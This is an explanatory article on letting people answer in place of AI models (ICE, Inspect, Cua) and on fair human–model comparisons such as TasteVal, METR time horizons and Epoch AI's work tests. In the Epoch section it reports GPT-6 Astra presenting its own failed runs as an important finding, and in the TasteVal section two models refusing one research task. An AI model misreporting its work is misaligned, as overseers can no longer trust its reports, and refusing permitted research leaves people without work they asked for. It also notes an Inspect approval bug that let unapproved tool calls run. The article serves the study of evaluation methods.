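# Letting a Person Answer in Place of the Model: Human Answers as a Baseline, as Training Data and as a Check on AI Agents

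## A person in the model's place: the idea and the software

Some software for building and testing AI systems lets a person take the model's place. The program sends the person the input the model would have received and uses the person's answer instead of the model's. The rest of the program stays the same. Researchers use this to compare people with machines on the same tasks, or to collect training examples for a model. Developers use it to check whether a task or a program works as intended.

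A program of about fifteen lines in *Q&A without context*, a chapter of a programming tutorial by the machine-learning lab Ought, shows how a person can answer in place of a model. The program takes a question, by default "What is happening on 9/9/2022?", and builds a prompt, the text that a language model receives and continues. The prompt consists of an instruction to answer, the question in quotation marks, and the word "Answer" followed by an opening quotation mark. The program sends the prompt to a model (usually GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020) and returns the reply up to the next quotation mark. If the developer adds `--mode human` to the command, the same prompt appears in the terminal, the developer types an answer, and the program returns that answer instead.

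The developer is now a stand-in, a person who receives the model's input and gives an answer that the program treats as it would the model's. A human run is one attempt at a task, or one pass through a program, with a stand-in answering.

Most programs of interest do more than pass on a single question. A model that has to repair code must open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. For that it needs a scaffold, the program that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. An agent is whatever performs the steps of the task, whether a model with its tools or a person. If the task is a test, a scorer then turns the answer or the finished work into a score, for instance by comparing the answer with a stored solution. Such a scorer gives the same answer the same score whoever produced it, which is a large part of the appeal of putting a person through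 the same program.

### Raters, approvers and users

"Human in the loop" can mean almost anyone who works with an AI system, whether or not they stand in for it. Cua, which makes tools for agents that operate a computer, uses the phrase in *Human-in-the-Loop* for people who answer in the model's place. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, use it for a developer who improves a program by studying its failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Intervention* uses it for an operator who sends messages to an agent at work. It is more useful to ask whose answer or action the scorer receives.

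Raters judge existing output that is not their own. Developers often train language models with such judgements: raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to imitate their picks and supplies the feedback in training, as Reppert and colleagues describe. The same people may produce work and rate other people's at different times. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production work, recruits the editors who complete its tasks and the graders who assess some of the submissions from the same pool. Editors do not grade their own work.

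An approver decides whether a model's proposed action may go ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes this role in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing AI models. A person can review every tool call (a request by the model to run a command or use some other tool) or only calls to certain tools, and can approve the call, reject it or end the attempt. The person cannot change the call, because the software provides no way to enter a modified one. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) reports that Inspect's human approver offered a "modify" option until a release in October 2026, and that before that release, a decision to modify with no modified call attached let the model's original call run.

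Finally, users say what they want and may help along the way, while the agent does the work. In Inspect, an operator can interrupt a running agent and send it a message, which it receives at the start of its next turn. The agent can also ask the operator a question through a tool called `ask_user`. The log marks the operator's messages as such. Whether a user is present can considerably affect what a test measures. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, notes in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that people mostly use these two coding scaffolds interactively and often check in on the agent's work. In METR's own tests, the agents get no human input.

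### ICE and its three modes

The program about 9/9/2022 runs on the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library. Ought released it with the tutorial in October 2022 to advance what it called process-based supervision, in which a model works through steps that a person can understand and check. The more usual approach judges only the final result. Splitting up tasks was also practical, because models at the time were too weak to do complex work in one go, so engineers chained many small calls together.

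A program that does this in ICE is a recipe. It splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to an agent. The subtasks come in a few fixed shapes, such as completing a text, choosing among options or giving a score. Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer*, the library's own description, adds that an agent receives no information about which recipe is calling it, and that it generally attempts whatever subtask it gets, however badly. Nor does the recipe's code need to name a particular agent. It contains the call `recipe.agent()`, and a global setting, the mode, determines who or what answers. (A finer setting can assign a particular agent to a particular type of subtask.)

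Ought defines a recipe in terms of a person, which is unusual for software. A recipe amounts to the claim that a person who "did a good job at each workspace in isolation" would end up with a good answer to the whole task. The definition doesn't mention a model. Ought allows that a guess about what machines can currently do may affect how someone splits up a task, but the recipe itself doesn't specify who performs it.

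This is useful because a wrong final answer can come from a badly done step or from a bad plan. A longer recipe in the full tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), answers a question about a research paper in two stages. An agent first judges, for each paragraph separately, whether it answers the question. The recipe then puts the three most promising paragraphs into a new prompt, and an agent answers from those. If the result is wrong, an agent may have misjudged a paragraph, or every step may have gone well but the answer was spread over five paragraphs and the recipe passed on only three. A careful human run can distinguish these causes. If a person does each step well and the result is still wrong, a better model will not fix the recipe. If the human run succeeds, the model is the likely cause of the error.

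Reppert and colleagues pursued the same goal differently in their case studies. Language models performed the steps, and the developer compared the results with known correct answers, then searched the record of the run for the step that had failed. Repeating this raised accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial from 25% to 65% on papers held back for testing. This method works well when somebody has already prepared correct answers. A person standing in for the model can be useful without them, if somebody can tell a good final answer from a bad one.

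Here is what happens to the short recipe in each mode.

- In machine mode, the default, the prompt goes to the model. ICE saves a trace of the run, which is a browsable record of function calls with their inputs and outputs. For this recipe it has two entries, one for the function that answers the question and one for the call to the agent, and the second shows the exact prompt.
- In human mode the prompt goes to the person at the keyboard, through the command line.
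- In augmented mode the person also answers, but the model has answered first and its reply is already there as the default.

In augmented mode, a person may stand in for the model or only approve its answer. Somebody who deletes the model's reply and writes a new one is standing in, while somebody who accepts the default is approving, and the answer that goes back into the recipe is the model's own. Often the person does something in between, such as changing a word or two, or giving an answer they would not have given had the screen been empty, since people lean towards an answer they have been shown. Researchers cannot tell from the returned text alone which of these happened. Augmented answers may therefore be an easy way to get better output, but they make a poor human baseline, which is a summary of human runs on a set of tasks against which researchers compare a machine's results.

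### Inspect: a person does the whole task

ICE puts a person in the model's place one prompt at a time. The other main way is to give the person the entire task to work through. *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, does this with a feature designed specifically to produce baselines.

An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of problems, called samples, a solver that produces an answer, and a scorer that marks it. Many tasks also have a sandbox, an isolated Linux environment where the work can do no harm outside. When a model takes the test, the solver is typically a loop in which the model requests a command, the scaffold runs it in the sandbox, and the output goes into the next prompt, until the model submits an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Human Agent* explains how to replace that loop with a person by adding `--solver human_cli` to the command.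 The dataset, sandbox and scorer configuration stay the same.

The person doing the task, called the baseliner, receives a description of it, a way to log in to the sandbox and a handful of commands. The institute's example is a problem from Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string called a flag. The baseliner searches for the flag in an ordinary terminal or code editor, then types `task submit` followed by the string. For tasks where the scorer inspects files in the sandbox, the baseliner can submit without typing an answer. A baseliner who gives up types `task quit`, and Inspect records an empty answer, which the scorer will presumably mark as wrong.

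Several features exist because the agent is a person. A clock times the baseliner's work, and the commands `task stop` and `task start` pause and resume it so that breaks such as lunch aren't counted. `task note` adds a remark to the transcript. Inspect also records the terminal session by default, and researchers can play it back to see how the baseliner reached an answer or where they got stuck. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, since late October 2026 Inspect has skipped the recording and given a warning when the baseliner logs in under a specially chosen user name and the sandbox runs on certain systems, including Kubernetes.

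Intermediate scoring, which is off by default, lets the baseliner type `task score` and a candidate answer to see how it would score before submitting it. On a puzzle with one correct string, this gives the person as many attempts as they like, so a comparison with a model that got one attempt would favour the person. Researchers can also give some Inspect agents several scored attempts to make the comparison fairer, but they have to remember to do so.

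A smaller problem is that a human run can be labeled with a model's name. In the institute's own example, the first line on the screen names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, even though a person is taking the test. Anyone who sorts old logs by model name could file the person's result under Claude.

Inspect's centaur mode, added in January 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026), is also a borderline case. Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* describes it as the human agent with a coding agent available for help. A person still logs in, works in the sandbox and submits, but may have handed most of the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Meridian Labs says the result measures people working together with a model. The help is less intrusive than in augmented mode, since the baseliner has to ask for it, but far more powerful, since it can carry out long stretches of the task. Neither mode measures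 what people do unaided.

### Cua: one action at a time

Cua's version is for agents that use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. The developer writes "human/human" where the name of a model would normally go. Each time the program needs the next action, it adds a request to a list on a web page, and a person selects the request and chooses the action. Cua's *Human-In-The-Loop* explains that the person can click on the screenshots shown on the page or use the other actions available to a model, such as typing text, pressing a key or calling a tool. The program then carries out the action.

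An Inspect baseliner can use any editor and work at full speed, whereas a person standing in for the model in Cua can use only the model's limited set of actions. This will be slower and more tiresome for the person, but it keeps their actions in the same form as the model's, which helps when saving the run as training data or checking by hand that a new tool works. Cua also suggests switching to a person when an automated agent gets stuck, in which case the finished run contains actions from both.

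A person can also replace only the part of the system that plans. Cua can pair a person with a grounding model, which locates buttons and other elements on a screen. The person then decides which of them to use.

Programmers have long used this design for convenience. In TextWorld, Microsoft's environment for text-based games, `HumanAgent` is a subclass of `Agent`, so the same code can run a game with either a person or a program as the player. The person also gets autocompletion for typed commands, which the program does not.

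### Where the substitution breaks

A person and a model that fill the same slot in a program are still not interchangeable, first because a person remembers earlier subtasks. ICE's machine agents keep no state between subtasks, so each works only from its prompt. The difference matters in ICE's debate recipe, in which two agents called Alice and Bob argue opposite sides of a question over eight turns. The code creates two separate agents, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that a single agent would work as well, because none of the agents in ICE carries hidden state "(except for humans)". In human mode, one developer plays both parts and so answers as Bob already knowing what Alice was planning to say.

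This matters most for the use that ICE's definition of a recipe seems to suggest. Another recipe in the tutorial breaks "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" into subquestions, has agents answer them, and supplies the answers as background for the original question. The prompt specifies that every subquestion must make sense on its own, since whoever answers it will not see the original. But a person who has just written the subquestions has seen it. If one of them is "What are the side effects?", the person knows that this means the side effects of creatine and answers accordingly. The human run succeeds, and the recipe then fails with a model that is given only the subquestion. One person answering every step therefore does not meet the "in isolation" condition in Ought's definition. Giving the steps to different people would come closer, and Ought had earlier run experiments of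 that kind.

A person answering in the model's place also remembers things from before the run began. The original question about 9/9/2022 can't be answered from its prompt. The tutorial's next recipe adds a background passage mentioning that Ought is running a hackathon that day, and the model then replies that a hackathon is happening. Anyone on Ought's staff could have given that answer without the passage. A developer testing a recipe in human mode is probably the person least able to notice that the prompt lacks something.

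The number of calls is another obstacle. The creatine recipe can break its subquestions into further subquestions. If each question yields five, one level of subquestions takes seven calls to an agent: one to write the subquestions, five to answer them and one for the final answer. Two levels take 37 calls, and three take 187. ICE sends calls to a model in parallel where it can, so many of the 187 run at once. One person standing in for the model has to take them one after another, and by the hundredth is unlikely to be doing "a good job" in the sense of the definition. Human runs of this kind of program are therefore practical only for small recipes or small parts of big ones, unless many people share the work.

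Another problem is that a person choosing between "Yes" and "No" just picks one, whereas a model can return a probability for each. The recipe for research papers depends on these probabilities, because it sorts paragraphs by their probability of "Yes" to find the best three. In the tutorial's example, the first paragraph gets about 0.02 and another gets 0.47. If the program stores a person's "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and the person says yes to six paragraphs, all six tie for first place. Python's sorting function leaves ties in their original order, so the recipe would continue with the three that come earliest in the paper.

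The tutorial's recipes for checking answers show the gap more plainly. In one, the model judges each step of a worked solution to a simple arithmetic problem. All four steps are correct, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18. A competent person would say yes to all four, and if each yes counts as 1, the product is 1. The model is too doubtful, but the two results are also different kinds of quantity, so a cut-off that works for one may be useless for the other. A developer could have the person type a number between 0 and 1 instead. That would give the recipe something to sort by, though a person's stated confidence may not behave like the probability that a model assigns to the word "Yes".

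Time is also hard to compare between people and agents. Psychologists often set deadlines in their experiments and count how often people miss them. *CogArena* (2026), which runs AI agents through interactive versions of behavioural experiments, switches the deadlines off for agents. No agent could then run out of time, and two of the benchmark's measures took the same value in every agent session, so they can't show how agents differ from people. Step counts are hard to compare too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared recordings of people and agents on 16 work tasks and found an average of 981.1 steps for people and 33.8 for agents. Much of that gap seems to come from how actions are recorded, since a person typing a short phrase produces one recorded action, while an agent can enter a whole file in one. Cua's interface reduces this problem by limiting the person to the model's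 own list of actions.

A person who takes the model's place in Inspect may also miss some of the instructions. The model sees the text of the sample plus anything the solver adds, and many task authors put important guidance in the solver, such as what form the answer should take. The human agent replaces the solver, so the person gets only what is in the dataset. This happened with Intercode CTF, and the task's maintainers had to modify it before people could attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that many existing tasks may have the same defect, and requires that the dataset's own text specify the task fully. ICE largely avoids this problem because the person sees the finished prompt, including everything the recipe adds.

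The person may also have information that the model lacks. The institute's guidance lets baseliners look things up in a web browser outside the sandbox, which gives them an advantage if the model has no web access. Neither the task's code nor the terminal recording shows this advantage. Fixing a task so that people can do it may also change what models see. If the maintainers move instructions from the solver into the dataset, models may receive them in different words or in a different place, in which case the earlier scores come from a slightly different test. The safe course is to run the models again on the revised version and compare the baseliners with those results.

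## What makes a comparison with human answers fair

A researcher who puts people and a model through the same program ends up with two sets of scores. To get from there to a statement such as "the model is better at this than people are", the researcher has to assume four things:

1. The people and the model did the same task.
2. They did it under comparable conditions.
3. The people represent the group that the statement is about.
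4. A given score means the same thing for both.

Any of these can be false without the scores looking odd.

### The same task

Different teams often produce the human and machine scores, and they may not use the same version of the task. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers how to fix problems in laboratory protocols. SecureBio recommends a version in which test-takers must pick every correct statement in a list. In its 2025 report on the model o3, OpenAI used an easier version with a single correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

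The same mismatch can spoil a comparison with people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues redrew its chart with published expert scores added. There the model beats the experts on three of six tests and is plausibly level with them on the others. But according to a note under the chart, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. If a question had five statements, a random guess would find the one right answer in the easier version 20% of the time, and the full set of right statements in the harder version about 3% of the time. So we can't tell from those scores whether the model or the experts knew more virology. As with a revised Inspect task, the remedy is to run the model again on the version the people took.

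### Comparable conditions

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker produces on a given occasion. A speaker with perfect competence can still perform badly when tired or distracted. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A low score reflects performance, and it shows a lack of competence only if nothing else about the test lowered the score.

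One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as, say, a school bus. They seem to show that machines see quite differently from people. However, the classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person looking at the same picture could call it anything, including "nonsense". In experiments published in 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked. People chose the machine's label far more often than chance would explain. So part of the apparent gap came from the form of the answer. (Only part, perhaps. Guessing what a machine would call a picture isn't the same as seeing a bus in it.)

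Firestone suggests putting the machine under the limits that people face, putting people under the machine's limits, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. The last suggestion implies that identical conditions may be unfair. A person who has never seen a puzzle format needs a few practice rounds, while a model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training. A person who has worked for 40 hours without sleep shows little about human ability, so Inspect stops its clock during lunch. And a person who has to use a model's clumsy tools may fail at things they do every day.

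A researcher who decides what each side "needs" can also decide which side wins. A reasonable rule is to match the condition the claim is about, let the other conditions suit each side, and report the differences. For example, both sides should get the same money if the claim is about cost, and the same chip time if it is about the use of scarce computer chips.

The number of scored attempts needs stricter control, because extra attempts directly raise the score. An agent that solves a puzzle on 30% of its tries will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. If people get five tries and the model gets one, a person with the same 30% success rate as the model will score almost three times as high.

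### The people named in the claim

Developers sometimes claim that a model scores "above human average" without defining the level of expertise they mean, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, citing earlier work. Such a phrase can mean at least four different things.

- The model is better than an average adult. This needs a broad sample of adults and makes most sense for skills that most adults use. On a virology test it says little, since most adults would be guessing.
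- It is better than a typical professional. This needs people who do the work for a living, recruited without picking out the stars.
- It is better than the best of a group. Here the size of the group matters. Suppose a model's scores come from exactly the same distribution as the experts'. It will beat one randomly chosen expert half the time, the best of three a quarter of the time, and the best of nine only a tenth of the time.
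- It is better than a person with AI tools. This needs baseliners who are free to use them, and it is the comparison to make when deciding whether a person still adds anything.

Even with the right people, the result of the comparison depends on how the researcher summarizes their scores. For example, nine professionals might score 12, 18, 25, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74 and 92 on a test where a model scores 57.

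| Summary of the nine people | Their score | The model, at 57, is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53 | above it |
| Median | 62 | below it |
| Best | 92 | far below it |

The model is "above the human average" but beats only three of the nine people, because those three scored low enough to pull down the mean. They may have been weak at the task, misread the instructions or given up. Without them, the mean rises to 70, well above the model's score. All of these summaries are accurate, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the scores can choose whether the model looks better or worse than people.

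In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to compare AI systems with people on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Their baseline would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree in the US. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to educated adults because real-world situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop by adulthood and improve through formal education.

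Each system would then get a percentile for each faculty, which is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. This avoids the choice between mean and median, since readers see where the system falls in the whole range. Burnell and colleagues count a system as able to match almost anyone in the sample if it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The 99th percentile has some of the same problem unless the sample is large, because among 200 people it depends on the top two or three.

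One objection is that educated adults are the wrong comparison for most of what worries or interests people about AI. A model that beats 99% of them at virology may still be far behind a virologist. Burnell and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want any system to be tested separately on the work it will do.

They describe the milestone below that one, a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties, as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at memory may not be the same people it beats at reasoning. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on every one would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the system would beat only one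 person in eleven on all ten.

The proposal also asks that people and AI systems get the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. Equal access to tools is awkward because Burnell and colleagues also want to test each AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They treat a calculator built into the system as part of what they are testing, although psychologists usually take calculators away from the people they test.

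### A score that means the same for both

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs on which the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements, and scores models by how often they agree with those judgements. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed on 60% of pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%.

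This supports the claim that Fable 5 agrees with researchers less than they agree with one another. It is weaker evidence that the model has worse judgement. A model that correctly predicted that a popular proposal would fail would lose the point, while a researcher who shared the popular view would gain it. A person can score well by having the same training and tastes as the judges, so the score partly measures how typical that person is of the field. Such a test cannot show that a model is better than the people who set the answers. To show that, somebody would have to carry out the proposals and see the results.

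### What developers disclose

A reader can only check these assumptions if the developer reports enough about the people. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer who uses a human baseline should describe:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them;
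- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the developer got them to perform at their best.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer some other point of comparison. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor baseline in full and still satisfy every item.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also helped write STREAM, compared the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose partly for their unusual detail. The companies had published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three reports used some variant of the virology test. The reports on o3 and Claude 4 gave human scores for it but no labelled confidence intervals, while the Gemini report gave the intervals but no human scores. Readers therefore couldn't tell from any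 of the reports whether a model's lead over the experts was larger than the noise.

The gaps were not limited to baselines. One part of the comparison had 23 items, which pooled the best practice from all three reports. At least one report met 16 of them at least partly, but the best-documented individual tests met only 11. None of the reports printed an example question from any of the tests, which is about the simplest way to let outsiders judge whether people and models faced the same task.

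### TasteVal: changing only the decision-maker

When a person and a model do research from start to finish, their results depend on both good ideas and fast coding. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the two in *TasteVal* to compare people and models on what they call experimental research taste, meaning how well someone designs experiments on a given problem and draws conclusions from the results.

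Each attempt has a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, describes experiments in words. The Coder is always the same agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code. It writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (a chip widely used for AI work) and reports the results without offering advice. Nobody tells the Coder whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

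The eight tasks are secret, to keep answers out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a task they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, trains the model and reports how well it predicts text in each language. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next. One monitoring model rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another removes the Coder's opinions from the reports. The Researcher sees a score after each submission, but the final result comes from separate data that the Researcher never sees.

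The budget is 40 hours of chip use within 120 hours overall. The 40 hours count only while the chip is busy, so a person can think for an afternoon without using any of them. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and none reached the overall limit.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts whose research experience matched their task. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short review before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which is hard to enforce over so many hours. At least two experts attempted each task, about three on average, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts at each task.

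The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the number of chip hours the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the number the model needs. If the expert needs 40 and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A second measure ignores speed and compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

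| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. It was more than twice as efficient as they were but ended only 14% further from the weak solution. The two measures differ even more in their trends among leading models. The efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score has been doubling every 14.6 months.

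The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because it sets their average attempt against the best of about three people. A model exactly as good as a typical expert would usually lose. The baseline used to calculate the multiplier is even stronger, because at each score it uses whichever expert reached that score fastest. So the result supports a stronger claim than "better than a typical expert", at least for these tasks.

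The 2.3 figure is less certain than the win itself. Its interval accounts for variation among tasks and among the model's runs, but Jaffe and Sherburn hold the experts' results fixed when they calculate it. The interval therefore leaves out the effect of which three people they recruited for a task, although the human scores varied a lot. They also compare the newest models with people only indirectly, because the multiplier can't measure how far a model exceeds the experts' best score. They compare these models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result, using ratios from models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and people. Those ratios differ up to ninefold between tasks.

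The setup may also have suited people less well than models. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' experiments per attempt and 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. The experts proposed about twice as many, but that explains little of the gap. Three quarters of their rejections were for vagueness, and the rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten chip hours, which suggests they were learning an unfamiliar way of working. A rejection uses no chip time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't count this as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. They also tested whether the split between Researcher and Coder hurts a model, and found no real difference. Opus 4.8 got 0.84 with the split and 0.80 when it also did its own coding. But experts who are used to reading their own code and logs may lose more. All 24 experts used a channel for asking about the Coder's progress, with a median of 28 questions each,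 while the models that used it asked a median of four.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusals as missing data, and when they score everyone on the other seven tasks, Opus 5.5 gets 2.25. This is the right choice for measuring competence, but a laboratory that needed the eighth task done would count a refusal as a failure.

With chip time matched, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The money spent on one expert attempt could have paid for about 32 attempts by the model.

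The people still did some things better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither side was very original. An AI labeller found no newly invented component in the models' 540 final submissions, and the experts' submissions also combined or modified known methods.

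The win may not extend beyond tasks like these, which have a fast and reliable score, fit on one chip, and pose a problem somebody else has already chosen. To see how much the score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop may be due to chance. No expert attempted the tasks without the score, so the 0.54 compares the model without the score to experts who had it, and hiding the score might have hurt the experts just as much.

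### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different human standard: the work it expects of an employee. It gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October 2026 round with 11 tasks and six models. The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the employee standard, although the two in the title lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

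Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that output from the leaders in the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on a grading list. They warn against reading this figure as progress towards automation. The items a model meets may be the easy ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so tight that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An output like that can meet many items on a list and still be unusable.

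TasteVal and Epoch's test therefore don't contradict each other. In TasteVal the model has to outdo particular people at one part of research, with a score to guide it. In Epoch's test it has to deliver finished work that a manager would accept, and much of that work depends on judgement. Epoch's tasks are closer to a real job, but the human side of the comparison is less definite. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every model output if a person had submitted it, but editors also revise plenty of drafts by good employees. To compare a model with a typical member of staff, one would want first drafts by staff, graded on the same list by people who didn't know who had produced them.

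The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing the ones that remain.

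## Measuring agents by how long people take

TasteVal and Epoch's test compare a model's work with people's work, while METR times skilled people on each task to measure the task's length in human working time. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because ordinary tests cover too narrow a range of ability. A test that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could partly pass cannot measure the ability of a 2025 model that gets everything right. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts both models on one scale. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes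 for o3. Their chart of this trend became one of the best-known in AI. According to *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR times a task

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. The shortest include picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A middling one is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and a long one is to make a financial program run 30 times faster on a graphics chip (eight hours). Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. For these, METR did the following:

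1. It recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.
2. It put them in the same computing environment as the agents. At the time this was METR's own platform, Vivaria. METR has since moved to Inspect.
3. It recorded their screens and sound so that reviewers could catch cheating, such as the use of AI tools.
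4. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.
5. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (For n times, this is the nth root of their product.)

METR used over 800 human runs lasting 2,529 hours in total. On the 66 tasks that take seconds, which METR's own staff did in a purpose-built web app, 236 of 249 runs succeeded. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 runs succeeded. An appendix lists the same 286 successes but roughly 460 attempts, on HCAST alone, so METR got no usable time from between 38% and 49% of the longer runs, depending on which count is used. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so researchers estimated one, for instance from similar tasks that people had finished.

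For seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, people were given eight hours to get the best score they could, instead of being timed until they finished. Each task therefore counts as eight hours long, and the average human score became the pass mark. That mark may be too high because people could use AI tools.

### From human times to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits this curve to the results:

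p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't dominate the result.

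If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5. For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1, using natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t).

| Task length | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4/(4 + 1) | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4/(4 + 4) | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4/(4 + 16) | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with the same h but β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In the 2025 study, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

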